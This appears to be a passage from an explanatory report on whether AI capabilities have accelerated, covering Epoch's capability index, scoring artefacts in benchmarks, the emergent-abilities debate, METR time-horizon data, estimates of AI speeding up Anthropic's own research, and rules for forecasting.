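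Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of ability. The researchers fitted eight curves to the models released up to a certain date, used each curve to predict later models, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the most accurate forecasts over six months. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of the other models.

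The change in 2024 was probably both a small jump and an acceleration, though on any one measure several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Epoch dates the best single bend in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, but there are too few record-setting models to date the change to the month.

Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models intensively by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

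A deeper objection concerns the scale. *General capability*, an essay on how people graph AI progress, argues that the index resembles IQ, in that the size of each interval comes from the statistical model's assumptions. Ten points at the bottom need not represent the same improvement as ten at the top. One could relabel the scores so that every AI model kept its rank and the acceleration disappeared. The index can still be useful, but a claim that AI is improving twice as fast is always relative to some scale, and is more convincing if a measure in different units also shows the speedup.

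*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) cites Epoch's bend as evidence that AI advances through long periods of stasis and sudden leaps. The bend is poor evidence for this pattern because the record was already rising by about 8 points a year beforehand.

Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, a record score of 174. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a rise of 14 or 15 points a year from there would have reached only 168 or 169 by the time Fable 5.2 was released. Fable 5.2 is therefore four to six months ahead of that trend. But the scores of individual models are usually uncertain by several points, so one model isn't enough to show that progress has accelerated again.

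### Why single tests look more sudden

Scores on individual tests often change much more sharply than the Epoch index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September on the same harness, the software that connects a model to the games. At its usual pace, the index would rise by about 7 points in that time.

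Part of the contrast comes from using percentages, which can't go below 0 or above 100. When Epoch built its mathematics index, it assumed that a model's chance of answering a question follows an S-shaped curve:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the table, s is 1 and ability rises in equal steps.

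| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −6 | 0.2% | |
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

A forecaster who saw only the scores would describe a long stasis, a burst and a plateau, although ability rose evenly. On this curve, raising the score from 0.5 to 62.7 percent takes 5.8 units of ability. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 percent takes slightly more, but almost nobody would have noticed that gain. Test designers unintentionally make this worse because they usually look for problems that current models fail. Scores on a new test therefore tend to start near zero, which hides much of the earlier progress.

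The percentages alone don't show whether underlying progress on ARC-AGI-3 was sudden or steady. Models may have improved unusually fast at such games, since developers know about the test and work on it.

A new model can also improve a lot on one test and only modestly on another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6 percent for its predecessor. On a programming benchmark, its score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 percent, and on a test of business tasks it didn't beat a rival from Google. An index that averages many such tests will change more smoothly than most of the individual scores.

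Yin and Wang found bursts of new records in their data on 385 AI tasks, as they did in other fields. Bursts on single tasks are therefore normal and give little reason to expect a jump in AI as a whole.

### The argument about emergent abilities

An earlier version of this dispute was about whether abilities jump as models get larger, rather than over time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, accuracy at arithmetic was near zero in the smaller versions of GPT-3 and rose sharply in larger ones.

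Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and a model earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of the sums. At 90 percent per digit it solves 35 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp rise in arithmetic scores became smooth. They also found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

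This explains many of the examples, but a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. For somebody who needs correct sums, the ability to produce them does arrive quickly. The all-or-nothing score may therefore be a good guide to when a model becomes useful, even though it poorly reflects what is happening inside the model.

Later work also found some sharp changes that partial credit doesn't remove. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the researchers scored the answers on a continuous scale. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting points. On certain tasks, models of the same size tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, and the proportion that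 learned it changed gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily mistake this gradual change in the odds of learning a skill for a sudden jump in ability.

By 2025 the dispute had narrowed. Scoring creates much of the apparent suddenness, but some skills appear abruptly in individual models, and Leonardo Berti and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that researchers still defined "emergent" inconsistently. Epoch avoided the definition in its 2026 study by examining only when progress sped up. None of these findings shows that many abilities must appear at once, which a jump in general ability would require.

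### Time horizons, and why they no longer help much

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a more natural unit, human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

In the METR data that Globaia charts, the longest time horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days. Epoch finds that this growth sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024, close to when its own index began rising faster. This agreement strengthens the case for an acceleration in 2024, though the evidence is weaker because both measures rely heavily on programming.

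The horizon is a fairly imprecise estimate even within its intended range. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. METR thought the upper end of the estimate's range, above 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. An S-shaped curve through the two published points is very flat, so small changes in the success rate change the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded on 55 percent of tasks lasting nearly five hours instead of 50, its horizon would be about 40 percent longer, which is two months of progress at the usual pace.

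METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The best models now exceed that limit, so the series can no longer show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

The main reason to expect a break in the trend is that AI might do the research that improves AI, which could push *a* above zero in the growth equation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more research effort, but further improvements become harder to find. If doubling total research effort more than doubles software quality, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even with the same computers. Eth and Davidson concluded from past rates of software progress that this feedback could plausibly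 overcome the growing difficulty.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, and automating part of it may have much less effect than automating all of it. Suppose AI does a fraction f of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast when f is 50 percent, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. A steadily rising share would make a modest difference for a long time and an enormous one near the end. Laboratories also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of computers, so the largest speedups are unrealistic.

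Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's share of research and development work. According to Globaia's account, the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated Claude's part in each. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a general request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. Claude led 1 percent of tasks in March 2026 and then 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent in the following months, but no task was fully automated.

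These figures probably exaggerate how sudden the change was, as an all-or-nothing score does. A slight improvement can move a task from "collaborates" to "leads", and many tasks may cross that line together. The ratings, which Claude helped to produce, also involve a lot of judgement. They matched staff ratings exactly 59 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent agreement between two members of staff.

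The share of work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. METR's researchers spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic trying to estimate that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their report, which found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, that means about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR's overall estimate was a factor of about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, though with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

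The size of the speed-up had been in doubt since April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A trend line with a bend at Claude Opus 4.5 implied progress 1.86 times as fast as before, but moving the bend to Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos, raised the estimate to 4.28 times. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in compute.

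METR's report answers much of this because it includes models Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

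There are still good reasons for doubt. When METR added other companies' models to the comparison, the speed-up fell to 1.4. That figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, because some of its later progress was then catching up, but it is too low if the rivals' older models had more training aimed at these particular tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

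Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

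In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR reasonably treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a report on risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain could mean. One reading is that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post concludes that a gain of that size is very unlikely.

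Individual and company-wide figures can differ this much and both be accurate. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. METR researcher Thomas Kwa uses similar reasoning when he uses the amount of code Anthropic's researchers write to estimate how much more productive they are, because work other than coding can become the bottleneck. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

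If machines can design better machines, as I. J. Good proposed, the pace of progress should keep rising. Writers at Scheme, whose argument Globaia summarizes, point out that METR's data fit a one-time increase in speed as well as they fit such a feedback loop. If the present pace holds, 2027 will see about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives four to five years' worth.

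AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the effect could be small or large. It has not caused a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Gaining 29 points in a year instead of 15 puts the company about 11 months ahead of its old trend, and the gain came through a series of models. A self-reinforcing loop is possible but unproven, and measurements over the next year or two should provide much better evidence than what is available now.

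### Forecasting rules

A forecaster should start by choosing a measure close to the outcome that matters, because Grace found that single features of a product jump more often than its overall performance. Someone predicting when AI can replace a team of programmers should look more at how reliably AI finishes whole projects than at a record on one coding test. The answer can also change a great deal with the reliability required. Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly 11 times as long at 50 percent success as at 80 percent, and closing that gap would take more than a year at the recent doubling rate.

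Forecasters can also watch any rival that is improving faster than the current leader and ask what keeps it from competing. Suppose an AI service costs ten times as much as a person for the same work, and its cost halves every year. It will match the person's cost in about 3.3 years. A year before that, it costs twice as much as the person and may have almost no customers. Two years later, it costs half as much and may have most of them. A forecaster who looked only at sales would see a jump, but one who followed costs could have predicted it. In AI research, the threshold to watch is the point at which the remaining human work no longer delays the rest.

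After a jump, forecasters should allow for a new rate of progress. In September 2024, someone could have treated o1-mini's score as a one-off gain and assumed that the index would keep rising by 8 points a year. They would have forecast about 144 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Faster progress after a jump doesn't always last, as the pyramids show, so forecasters should still give the old rate some weight until they have several later results.

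Continuous progress may give very little warning. If horizons double every 129 days, AI will go from doing tasks that take a person less than three days to doing tasks that take a working month in just one year. The public may also learn of this progress late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models in METR's study between July and October 2026, and the report came out in November.

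When progress is smooth, people can also disagree about whether anything important has happened. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. In November the company decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not be so confident given METR's findings. The pace METR estimated was also faster than specialists had expected. Three months earlier, in August 2026, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a pace that fast less than a 4 percent chance.
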